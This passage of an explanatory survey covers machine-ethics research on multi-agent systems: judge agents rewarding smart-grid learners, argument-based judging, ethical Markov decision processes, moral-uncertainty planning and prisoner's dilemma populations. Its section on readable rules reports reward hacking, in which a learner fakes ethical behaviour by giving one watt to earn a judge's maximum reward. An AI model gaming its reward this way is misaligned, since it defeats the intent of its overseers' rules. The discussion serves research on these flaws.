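If all six ratings are neutral, the reward is 0.5. The learner receives the average of the four judges' rewards.

Suppose that, during a shortage, a home consumes 800 watts from the micro-grid, gives 100 from its battery and buys 200 from the national grid at a price above its budget. The following verdicts are illustrations based on the four values, not output from the program.

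| Judge | Rated moral | Rated immoral | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of supply | Consuming, buying | Giving | 2/3 |
| Affordability | Nothing | Buying | 0 |
| Inclusiveness | Giving | Consuming | 1/2 |
| Environmental sustainability | Giving | Buying | 1/2 |

The average is about 0.42. If the home acts the same way but doesn't buy, the supply judge's reward falls to 1/2, but the affordability judge's rises to 1/2 and the sustainability judge's to 1. The average rises to about 0.63, so the home learns to avoid such purchases during shortages.

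The average takes the place of the missing theory of the right. It gives every value the same weight in every situation, and no judge can veto an action. One example is a hospital that is critically short of energy, where comfort should outweigh sustainability. Fixed weights would not solve this, because sustainability should come first in other situations. Chaput and colleagues suggest that the judges could argue with one another, or that a "meta-judge" could set the reward.

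### How the learners learn

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favors the actions that lead to higher rewards, without being told which action was correct. A simple agent of this kind keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the rewards that will follow from taking that action in that situation.

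Such a table becomes too large when actions are amounts of energy. The learners in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) choose six amounts. The paper calculates that even two, each from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in steps of one, give 1,001 × 1,001 possible actions, or more than a million.

The QSOM and QDSOM algorithms use self-organizing maps, which represent a continuous range with a limited number of typical points. One map matches the 11 observations to the most similar typical situation. The learner picks a promising action from that situation's row in a table, and a second map converts the action into six amounts. The learner then changes these amounts slightly at random. If the result is better than expected, the second map shifts toward the changed amounts. QDSOM uses a dynamic type of map that keeps adjusting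 throughout the run.

After each reward, the learner updates the table:

```
new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)
```

Here α sets how fast the learner changes its estimates, and γ sets how much future rewards count. A learner can therefore accept a bad verdict now for better ones later, for example by buying energy before a shortage. The judges need rules only for the current step. The Robin Hood agent in the 2016 program could not steal in order to give, but these learners can discover such sequences by trial and error.

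Chaput tested the algorithms separately, using mathematical formulas instead of judges to calculate the rewards. According to the thesis's final chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the algorithms learned better than DDPG and MADDPG, two established methods based on neural networks. Learning was harder with more agents, but the results were still satisfactory with 50. The comparison supports the choice of learning algorithm but does not measure the quality of the judges' rules.

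### Adding and removing judges

Chaput and colleagues tested the judges in seven scenarios. Four had a single judge each. The default scenario had all four judges throughout, the incremental scenario introduced them one at a time, and the decremental scenario began with all four and removed them one at a time. The simulations used a small neighborhood with 20 homes, five offices and a school, and a medium one with 80 homes, 19 offices and a school. They ran each set of simulations 20 times for 10,000 steps.

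In the default scenario, the average reward rose for most of the run, though less than Chaput and colleagues wanted. It then fell toward the end, largely because of inclusiveness. They could not tell whether the learning algorithm or their moral rules caused this. Inclusiveness had more rules than any other value, which may have made it harder to learn.

Introducing the judges one at a time reduced the problem. The learners still learned sustainability, and they did slightly better on inclusiveness than in the default scenario. Chaput and colleagues report that the decremental scenario shows that rules can also be removed, but they give no detailed results for it. Rewards varied the most for schools, probably because a school can move far more energy than a home.

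Average scores in the small and medium neighborhoods did not differ significantly (p = 0.83), and Chaput and colleagues conclude that the method scales. The high p-value does not prove that the scores were equal, and running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but the result is encouraging for neighborhoods of up to 100 buildings.

All these scores come from the same judges that trained the learners, so they measure how well the learners obeyed the rules, not whether people would find their behavior ethical. In the thesis, Chaput proposes a test in which people read descriptions of a machine's actions and a human's and say which of the two seems less moral, but nobody ran it on the learners.

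### Readable rules, unreadable learners

Separating the judges from the learners makes it easier to change the system's ethics. If residents decide that a value matters less, a designer can edit or remove one judge, and the learners adapt while they continue to work. A system that learns ethics from examples of human behavior would probably need new examples and retraining. But the judges' rules apply only to energy, so a different task needs new rules.

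The separation also lets residents and regulators read the rules that the judges apply. A rule about giving energy is easier to understand than a mathematical reward function, although Chaput and colleagues did not test this with users. But the rules describe only the behavior that the judges reward. A learner's actions depend on its maps and its table of numbers, which contain no concept of generosity or fairness. After someone edits the rules, the learner may keep its old habits for some time, so a regulator who read only the new rules could wrongly predict its behavior. The method also offers no proof that a learner will obey any rule.

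A learner can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose, which engineers call reward hacking. In machine ethics, this would amount to learning to fake ethical behavior. Chaput's example is an agent that circles a goal forever, collecting rewards without reaching it. Under the sample rule, giving one watt earns the same rating as giving 500, so the home in the example could give one watt and receive the sustainability judge's maximum reward if all its other ratings from that judge were neutral.

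Changing the size of the rewards may not be enough to prevent such problems. Researchers who train agents to follow norms report on Robohub that, in some scenarios, an agent will either ignore the norms or "procrastinate", whatever rewards the designer chooses. They responded with a method that punishes violations, but they had to set the penalties by trial and error. Their next step, described in AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), combines that method with learning for several objectives at once.

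### Judges that weigh arguments

Benoît Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Christopher Leturc replaced the logic rules with arguments in *AJAR* (2023). Each judge still has one value but now has a graph of arguments for and against the claim that the learner respected that value. ETHICAA had used arguments to choose a program's own action, whereas AJAR uses them to judge another agent's.

Each argument has a condition that makes it active, and some arguments attack others. According to EthicsAI's documentation page *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, the judge computes the "grounded extension", the set of active arguments that survive attack. The judge accepts every active argument that nothing attacks and discards the arguments that those attack. It then repeats both steps on the remaining arguments until nothing changes.

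A designer could use an attack to close the loophole of the one-watt gift:

- A: "The home gave energy" (in favor).
- B: "The gift was tiny" (neutral), which attacks A.
- C: "The home had almost nothing left to give" (neutral), which attacks B.

If a home with a full battery gives one watt, A and B are active. B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so the judge discards A and the home gets no credit. If the battery is almost empty, C is also active. C defeats B, so the judge keeps A.

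The judge then converts the surviving arguments into a reward. Chaput (2026), in *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*, gives two of the possible formulas:

```
simple = surviving pros / (surviving pros + surviving cons)
diff   = surviving pros / all pros − surviving cons / all cons
```

Suppose a judge has four arguments in favor and two against, and half of each group survives. The simple formula gives 2/3, a fairly good score on its scale from 0 to 1. The second formula gives 2/4 − 1/2 = 0, the middle of its scale from −1 to 1. The same surviving arguments can count as praise or as a neutral verdict, depending on a formula that a resident looking at the graph would not see.

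Chaput considers logic rules and argument graphs equally expressive in theory, but graphs easier for users and regulators to understand. The learners also did better with AJAR than with the logic judges, whose rules Chaput calls perhaps "too naive". One reason is that a logic judge rates exactly six amounts, so its reward can take only 13 values. An AJAR judge can have any number of arguments, so it can reward small improvements that a logic judge would miss.

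### What the average hides

AJAR still merged the judges' rewards into one number. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, another chapter of Chaput's thesis, shows that this can hide conflicts between values from the learner. Suppose one action scores 0.5 on each of two values, a second scores 1 and 0, and a third scores 0 and 1. All three average 0.5, so the learner has no basis for choosing among them and cannot detect that the first is a compromise while the other two each sacrifice a value. Using the lowest score instead of the average hides other differences, since scores of 0.2 and 0.2 then look the same as 0.2 and 0.8.

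The solution in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, by Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, is to keep a separate Q-value for each moral value and ask the user about real conflicts. The learner first explores actions with five sets of weights, one that treats the four values equally and four that each favor one value. In the second phase, it compares each action's Q-values with the highest they could have been if every reward had been perfect. The user sets a minimum percentage of that maximum for each value. If an action meets all the minimums, the learner may carry it out without asking.

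If no action does, the situation is a dilemma for that user. The program removes any action if another is at least as good on all four values and clearly better on at least one. It then removes near-duplicates. The user picks one of the remaining actions and defines a context, such as a range of hours and battery levels, in which the learner should repeat that choice.

In a test with one of the researchers as the user, filtering reduced 45 possible actions to an average of four. The learner requested a new context 42 times in 10,000 steps, mostly near the start. Because the user already knew the system, the test shows that the method can work but not that residents could manage it.

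A separate test used 20 random sets of weights to see what the learners could achieve. Each resulting policy scored close to perfect on at least one value, but only about 0.2 on environmental sustainability. If individual actions fall similarly short, a resident who demanded at least 60% for sustainability would face a dilemma at almost every step. The learner would present these dilemmas as conflicts between values, although better exploration might have found an action that met all the resident's minimums.

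*Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* (Chaput, 2025) reports a questionnaire in which people tried a mock version on four situations. Respondents had trouble setting percentages without a concrete case. Most liked being asked to settle dilemmas (75 favorable answers, 17 unfavorable), though one person wanted automation, citing "other things to do". Some also wanted to adjust the proposed actions directly, which is difficult because the learner chose each action as part of a longer sequence.

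Letting users decide also raises a question of fairness. Inclusiveness concerns the neighbors, but each resident decides how much it counts in their own building. A resident who always chooses comfort leaves less energy for everyone else. The other learners cannot refuse to share with that building in particular, because they do not see one another's actions or judge one another. Only the central judges have the data to identify a selfish neighbor, and all they can do is lower its reward.

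### A judge that learns

The smart-grid judges apply fixed rules to agents that learn. In *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS* (2021), Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues present a judge that itself learns. Their system checks whether a customer-service agent, human or artificial, follows the company's code of conduct, and it learns a new rule when it has no suitable one.

Six agents on the JaCaMo platform work in sequence. The first passes on the customer's question, and the second answers it. The third extracts the answer, and the fourth translates it into answer set programming. The fifth evaluates whether the answer is ethical and gives a justification, and the sixth sends the result to the employee. The designers use Moise to assign these duties as explicit norms and to give the monitoring role authority over the employee role.

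Codes of conduct contain broad principles such as honesty and confidentiality, and experts cannot write detailed rules for every case. If the solver cannot reach a verdict, the evaluating agent uses inductive logic programming to learn a logical rule from examples and adds it to its knowledge base. People can read such a rule, unlike a table of Q-values, but the agent could learn a bad rule from a bad example.

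An alert about one answer gives an employee clearer feedback than an average of four scores, and the justification shows what to correct. However, the alert arrives after the employee has answered, and the system does not make the employee change. The prototype's translator also handles only simple sentences with a small vocabulary. Today's language models could translate far more, but a mistranslated answer would still lead to a wrong verdict, even if the code of conduct was sound.

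### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later research has taken up both the arguments and the merged rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, builds on AJAR. Chaput co-supervised another thesis, described in LIRIS's *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, that uses the smart grid to examine how hard it is to evaluate ethical alignment. That thesis also develops learning methods for users whose preferences change and for users who do not accept that a gain on one value makes up for a loss on another.

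Chaput and three colleagues in Lyon and Saint-Étienne are working on ECIÉA, a project that runs from January 2026 to December 2027. Chaput presented its new test environment, *Ethical Gardeners*, in January 2026. Gardeners move around a grid of polluted soil, plant flowers and sell them once they are mature. A rose sells for 10 and removes five units of pollution per step once it is mature. A daisy sells for 2 and removes one unit per step as soon as it is planted. Selling a flower earns money but ends its effect on pollution, and planting only roses harms biodiversity.

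The team uses some of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as stand-ins for moral values because the goals already have detailed definitions from which to build arguments. In January 2026, the gardeners' rewards were still mathematical formulas, which the team planned to replace that year with argument graphs that give each argument a degree of strength. For 2027, the team plans to have the system explain its rewards in a dialogue and to design an experiment on whether non-specialists understand AJAR's judgments.

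## Moral values over sequences of actions

The 2016 judgment process rates one action at a time and does not account for chance, whereas a Markov decision process covers sequences of actions with uncertain results. Each transition between states has a reward, and the best policy (a choice of action for every state) has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

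*Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache et al., 2023) derives the rewards from moral values. In this model the agent plans with its own values, whereas the smart-grid learners got their rewards from external judges.

### Least harm first

Each value has a sign that depends on the agent: +1 if the agent considers it positive, −1 if negative and 0 if neutral. Obedience, for example, can be positive for one agent and negative for another. Each transition also has a number for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it betrays it and 0 if the value is irrelevant. Together, the two numbers give four moral effects:

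| | Transition promotes it | Transition betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value | Causes good | Prevents good |
| Negative value | Causes harm | Prevents harm |

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, call a transition's numbers its "moral worth". They also write "repair" instead of "prevent", since in their model an agent can only undo harm that it caused earlier. The agent counts the four effects separately and first looks for the policies with the lowest harm score:

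```
harm score = harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired     (0 < ε < 1)
```

Among those policies, it keeps the ones that do the most good. If it also has an ordinary task, it then picks the policy that performs the task best. The term with ε makes repairing harm worth slightly less than avoiding it. The 2024 paper compares three policies, whose harm scores here use ε = 0.1 and no discount for later rewards:

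| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 |

The agent chooses blue. Without ε, blue and green would tie, and an agent could harm someone and make up for it later with no moral penalty.

Stojanovski and colleagues put avoiding harm first so that the agent never does harm for the sake of a greater good. Because the scores are expected values, even a tiny difference in risk settles the choice. An ambulance would stay parked if driving to a patient put pedestrians at the slightest risk, unless the designer also counted abandoning the patient as a harm. Discounting creates another problem, because postponing a harm lowers its score.

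### What ethics costs a driverless car

Stojanovski and colleagues tested the single-agent model on a simulated car that chooses its roads and speeds in a city. They encoded three kinds of ethics. Divine command theory forbids certain states, and prima facie duties require certain actions in certain states. Virtue ethics gives the car the conduct of a moral exemplar to follow, or bad conduct to avoid. The car causes harm if it deliberately departs from the exemplar's conduct, but only prevents good if it does so by accident.

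The "price of morality" is the percentage of value the car loses compared with a car that has no ethics. Some of the results for three trips, rounded, were:

| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive at high speed | 26% | 26% | 34% |
| Duty to drive slowly among many pedestrians | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| Exemplar: normal speed among few pedestrians, low speed among many | 36% | 37% | 44% |
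| Avoid highways and school roads | 12% | 52% | 0% |
| The last two together | 64% | 128% | 50% |

These losses depend on how the designers scored travel, so they don't show how much a real car would lose by acting ethically. But the test shows that one model can express all three kinds of ethics. An earlier method by Justin Svegliato and colleagues needed a separate constraint for each kind, and there might be no policy that satisfied it.

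The result for the ban on driving at normal or high speed among many pedestrians doesn't fit the description. The ban caused no loss on any trip, yet it seems to require the same conduct as the duty in the table, which caused losses of 15% to 22%. The program may have banned only normal speed, which would have left the car free to go faster.

### Truth, privacy and loyalty

With signs alone, an agent cannot rank truth above privacy. Stojanovski, in *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents*, a set of slides, adds weights and levels of importance. In the example, Anna discovers that Bob is lying to Claire and wonders whether to tell her. Suppose Anna has the table of values printed in the slides:

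| Level | Truth | Privacy | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The size of each number is the value's weight. A transition can now promote or betray a value to any degree, and the program multiplies that degree by the weight. Positive products count as good and negative ones as harm. The agent maximizes good minus harm on level 1 and uses level 2 only to break ties between policies. Avoiding harm therefore no longer takes priority over doing good, and promoting truth enough can make up for betraying privacy.

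Suppose that telling Claire promotes truth and betrays privacy and loyalty, each to degree 1, and that keeping quiet does the reverse.

| Anna's choice | Truth | Privacy | Level 1 total | Level 2 (loyalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Claire | +2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Keep quiet | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Anna tells Claire, and loyalty does not affect Anna's decision. If truth and privacy had equal weights, both choices would score 0 on level 1, and Anna would stay quiet because of loyalty.

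Planning ahead can change which action scores best. Suppose Anna can also give Bob a day to confess, which betrays truth to degree 0.25 and so lowers the score by 0.5. If he confesses, the score rises by 2 for truth, and nobody's privacy is harmed. If he doesn't, she tells Claire, for a score of 1. If Bob confesses with probability p and later scores are not discounted, waiting scores −0.5 + 2p + (1 − p) = 0.5 + p. This is higher than the score for telling Claire today if Bob is more likely than not to confess.

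### Empathy with another agent's values

In the multi-agent version, each agent has its own table. Bob considers privacy more important than truth, and Stojanovski writes that Anna will not tell Claire if she takes his values into account. How far she does so depends on her empathy, λ, a number from 0 to 1. With Bob as the only other agent, the formula for good minus harm reduces to:

```
Anna's empathetic score = A + (1 − λ) × A + λ × B
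```

A is the score from Anna's table, and B is the score from Bob's. Suppose Bob gives privacy a weight of 3 and truth a weight of 1. Telling Claire then scores 1 on Anna's table and −2 on Bob's, so the formula gives 2 − 3λ. Keeping quiet gives the opposite, 3λ − 2. Anna tells Claire if her own empathy, λ, is below two-thirds and keeps quiet if it is above.

This kind of empathy concerns what Bob considers moral, not what benefits him. By contrast, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) builds altruism and fairness into the players' payoffs. Taking on another agent's values is risky. If Bob's table listed robbery as good, empathy would make robbery look better to Anna.

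The formula also requires both tables to use the same scale. If Bob multiplied all his weights by ten, his priorities would stay the same, but Anna would keep quiet whenever her empathy was above about 0.1. So an agent that declares its own weights has a reason to exaggerate them.

With more than two agents, Anna has a separate empathy for each group of others. The model calculates a group's good by adding 1 to each member's good and multiplying the results. This favors equal shares. If two people each receive 3, the group's good is 4 × 4 = 16, but if one receives 6 and the other nothing, it is 7 × 1 = 7. Stojanovski uses the same formula for harm, where it favors unequal shares. A harm of 6 scores 7 if one person bears it all and 16 if two people share it equally, so an empathetic agent would choose to harm only one person.

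### Sharing scarce goods

The program starts by giving every agent a random policy. It then takes the agents in turn and replaces each one's policy with its best response to the others' current policies. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Stojanovski states that such an equilibrium exists if empathy is uniform across all groups. That guarantee would no longer hold if an agent gave its friends more empathy or gave robbers none.

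Stojanovski implemented this version on a simulated problem in which agents repeatedly claim necessities and luxuries. Famine and waste are negative values, and enjoying luxuries is a positive one. If two agents of the same type claim the same item, the clash may destroy it. If it survives, each agent is equally likely to get it.

Suppose two hungry agents want the last necessity, a clash destroys it half the time, and famine is on the top level. If both claim it, each has a 25% chance of getting it. An agent without empathy will always claim it, because 25% is better than nothing. By the empathy formula, if the other agent claims the item, an agent with λ above 0.5 does better to hold back. In general, λ must exceed 1 minus the chance of destruction, so the more likely a clash is to destroy the item, the less empathy an agent needs to hold back.

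The model does not specify which agent should hold back. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, and the program's random start and the order of turns can determine which one results. The program also needs every agent's table and policy, which agents in an open system would not have access to.

Stojanovski reports that the level of empathy affected the results in runs with three "light" agents and one "heavy" one. The slides give a single list of values for all the agents, so the runs tested sharing rather than moral disagreement. Anna's dilemma is only an illustration. Planning with a partial view of the world, representing intentions, and finding approximate solutions are still proposals.

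### One planner, several theories

A single agent can also be unsure which moral theory to follow. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that uses several theories, each with its own units. For example, a utilitarian theory adds up welfare, while a ban on stealing only records whether a theft occurred. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories or leave them equal.

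The planner uses "hypothetical retrospection", a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that evaluates a decision in hindsight from each possible outcome, given what the agent knew when it decided. An outcome counts against a policy under a given theory if another policy could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects from the start. The second condition keeps a policy from being penalized for bad luck. The planner adds up the probabilities of all such outcomes for each theory, and the total is the policy's "non-acceptability". It picks the policy with the lowest total. An outcome does not count against a policy under one theory if the policy is preferable under a higher-ranked theory.

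In one example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. If he waits the two hours until his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Each death counts as −10.

| | Hal waits | Hal steals |
|---|---|---|
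| Expected utility | −8.4 | −5 |
| Utilitarian objections | 0.84 | 0 |
| Objections from the ban on stealing | 0 | 1 |
| Non-acceptability | 0.84 | 1 |

If the theories are equal, Hal waits and probably dies. If utilitarianism ranks higher, he steals.

For their experiment, Kolker and colleagues divided time into ten-minute steps. At each step without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying. There is also a 20% chance that someone catches him on the way to Carla's house. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

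| Theories | Hal's choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |

Here Hal steals despite an equally ranked ban, whereas in the simple example he waited. The likely reason is that he rarely gets as far as the theft. He must first survive the walk, avoid capture and survive the search, and the probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. The ban adds exactly this much to the non-acceptability. The planner therefore treats a theft as less unacceptable if it will probably fail, although someone who believed in an absolute ban would object to Hal setting out at all.

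The planner took at most about 60 milliseconds to solve each version. But the number of outcomes to compare can grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### From several theories to several agents

The insulin experiment is close to a problem with two agents, since each of its two welfare theories covers one person. Anna could use the same method by storing Bob's ethics and Claire's as two theories and choosing the plan with the lowest non-acceptability. This would not require a common scale, as empathy does, so Bob would gain nothing by multiplying his weights.

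Bob could still gain influence if other people share his ethics, because objections add up across theories. If Anna stored one theory per person, five friends with the same ethics as Bob would add five more sets of objections. She would have to decide whether to count people or distinct ethical views. A planner with only its own theories doesn't face this question, because it has no reason to store the same theory twice.

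The method works less well when several agents act. In Hal's problem, Carla makes no choices, and what happens to her depends on chance. If she could lock her door or offer to share, Hal's best plan would depend on hers. The two hungry agents have the same difficulty. A single planner controlling both would give the item to one of them, but if each plans alone, they may destroy it.

Ranking also means something different when the ethics belong to different people. A planner that ranks utilitarianism above a ban on stealing expresses a preference between theories, but ranking Carla's ethics above Hal's gives one person priority over another, which Hal has no reason to accept. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri describe combining agents' personal values into one set for the group, according to an ethical principle chosen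 in advance. Agents that disagree about principles may disagree about that one too. Using several principles does not remove the problem. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) combine principles to offset the weaknesses of each, but note that the principles can conflict.

Voting may suit agents better than ranking. Kolker and colleagues mention a method by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman in which moral theories vote on each action with a limited budget. Giving every agent the same budget would let each show how much a decision matters to it without ranking any agent's ethics above another's. But the agents would have to accept the result even when they lost.

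A planner also has full access to its own theories, while Anna has to rely on what Bob tells her about his. Bob is lying to Claire, so he has a reason to claim that he values privacy above everything else.

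## Learning agents with different moral rewards choose partners

An agent that distrusts what others say about their values can still choose partners by watching how they behave. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) simulates populations of agents that do this. The agents have nine kinds of motive, from kindness to aggression, and learn by trial and error which partners and moves bring them the most reward. They do not store moral rules or try to work out what another agent values.

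### The game and the rewards

The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | Agent 0, partner 4 |
| Agent defects | Agent 4, partner 0 | 1 each |

An agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever its partner does. But two defectors earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

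After every game, each agent receives a reward. A selfish agent's reward is its payoff. The other eight types receive a moral reward instead, so such an agent can get a low payoff and still receive the highest reward its formula allows. The next table shows the rewards calculated from the published formulas.

| Type | Source of the reward | Both cooperate | Only partner defects | Only agent defects | Both defect |
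|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological | Penalty for defecting against a cooperator | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Virtue (equality) | Equal payoffs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Virtue (kindness) | Cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | Minus the sum of both payoffs | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious deontological | Defecting against a cooperator | 0 | 0 | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 |
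| Virtue (inequality) | Unequal payoffs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Virtue (aggression) | Defecting | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For the two deontological types, a "cooperator" is a partner who cooperated in its previous game, even if that game was against somebody else. The ordinary deontological agent can only avoid a penalty, not gain a reward, and it faces no penalty for either move if its partner defected in that previous game. An equality agent gains by making the same move as its partner, because their payoffs are then equal whether both cooperate or both defect.

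These rewards capture little of the moral theories they are named after. The kindness agent receives a reward of 5 for cooperating, whatever its reasons and even when cooperating only benefits a bully. Each reward also merges the theory of the good with the theory of the right, so the agent has no separate principle for resolving conflicts between values.

### Fixed pairs

The four prosocial rewards come from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023). In that study, two agents played each other 10,000 times, with slightly different payoffs, and could not change partners. By the end, the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents always cooperated with one another, but a selfish opponent exploited them in all 100 runs. Equality agents avoided this by defecting against selfish opponents in every run, but they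 also defected against each other in half of the runs and exploited the other moral agents in 15% to 20%. With longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate.

Letting agents choose their partners looked like a promising way to protect cooperators. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) found that purely selfish agents who could choose partners learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with others. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues thought that partner choice by utilitarian agents might also lead mostly to cooperation, since a utilitarian earns more reward with a cooperative partner.

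### One round

The 2024 populations have 16 agents. In each round:

1. Every agent sees the last move of each of the other 15.
2. It picks the partner that it expects to bring the most reward, or a random one 10% of the time. The partner cannot refuse.
3. The two players see each other's last move and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each makes a random choice 5% of the time.
4. The game gives them their payoffs, and each agent's own formula turns these payoffs or moves into a reward.
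5. The agents update their estimates. Each has two small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. Both players learn from the game, but only the agent that did the choosing learns from the choice.

The same reward trains both networks. A popular agent plays several games in a round, while an unpopular one may play only with the partner it chose. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times, for 30,000 rounds each time.

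### Cooperation in nine populations

Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, when utilitarian or kindness agents were the majority. With a deontological majority, it settled at about 60%, and with an equality majority it was lower still. It was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority, because mutual defection gives the smallest total payoff.

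The first three figures partly reflect which agents were in the population. In each case, ten of the 16 were utilitarian, deontological or kindness agents, and all three types learn to cooperate almost every time. If every agent played equally often and the other six always defected, the cooperation rate would be about 63%. The results differ from 63% partly because agents choose their partners. When a cooperator picks another cooperator, both moves are cooperative, but when it picks a defector, only one is.

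Selfish agents mostly defected in every population except the one with an equality majority, where they learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, who cooperated about as often. Their cooperation can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent earns more in any single game by defecting. Selfish agents may also have learned to cooperate because equality agents do best by matching their partner's move. If equality agents predict that move from the partner's last one, a selfish agent that cooperates now is more likely to meet cooperation in its next game.

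### Who chose whom

| Majority type | Minority types that became popular | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Anti-utilitarian, aggressive | A deontological agent cannot break its norm with a defector |
| Malicious deontological | Deontological, kindness | They cooperate, so they are easy to betray |
| Selfish | Deontological, kindness, utilitarian, inequality | They often cooperate even with a defector |

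The deontological agents cooperated almost every time, yet they preferred partners who exploited them. They receive a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, but none for defecting against a partner who defected last time or for being exploited. Half of an agent's random moves will be defections, which is 2.5% of all its moves, so the penalty averages 0.125 per game when its partner cooperated last time. The agent therefore avoids penalties most reliably by choosing a defector.

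As a result, deontological agents earned the lowest payoffs of any type, while the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents they chose did especially well. The deontological agents succeeded by their own standard, because they collected few penalties. Tennant and colleagues call this behavior self-sabotaging and warn that narrowly defined norms can harm a whole population.

Popularity in these populations does not imply approval. The malicious agents chose kind partners to betray them, and the anti-utilitarian agent avoided deontological agents because their cooperation raised the total payoff. Selfish agents were not particularly unpopular, despite defecting often. The malicious agents did not always defect, probably because cooperating made others more likely to pick them.

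### What an explicit judgment would add

An agent in this experiment sees only each potential partner's last move. If a kindness agent and a malicious agent both cooperated last time, they look the same. An ethical image computed from many acts would distinguish them more reliably, even without information about their motives. The agent also doesn't see whom the last move was against, so a potential partner that has just defected against a bully looks like a bully itself.

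The deontological agent's norm applies only to its moves in the game, so it is free to choose any partner. Choosing a partner could also have its own explicit moral rule, as trust does in Cointe and colleagues' model. If the rule were "choosing an agent that habitually exploits others is immoral", the agent would have a reason to reject the aggressive partner.

A designer could get much the same behavior without explicit ethics by penalizing the agent for choosing a defector. The self-sabotage arises partly because the same reward is used for two decisions. In the experiment, the problem appeared only after training, whereas someone reading written rules might notice in advance that none of them covers partner choice. However, rules would not give the agent any more evidence about its partners.

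### Language models with different moral types

A team led by Tennant has since used utilitarian and deontological rewards to train agents built on language models, which can reason about one another in words. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that the training carried over to similar games but argues that the games were too alike to show that the agents had learned a general moral framework.

Other researchers assign a morality in the prompt. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, placed eight agents running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. The agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. There were two agents of each moral type at the start, and children inherited their parents' type:

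- Selfish agents care only about themselves.
- Kin-focused agents also care about their relatives.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
- Universal agents care about everyone.

In most runs, the agents could see one another's types, but in four they had to infer them from behavior. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

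| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Kin-focused agents benefited from hidden types, because others mistook their generosity to relatives for general goodwill until they had known them for a while. Universal agents helped everyone, so they did not need to judge anyone and gave others little reason to misjudge them. Zhou and colleagues call the time spent judging and the risk of error the "cost of moral judgment", and conclude that universal agents do best when this cost is high.

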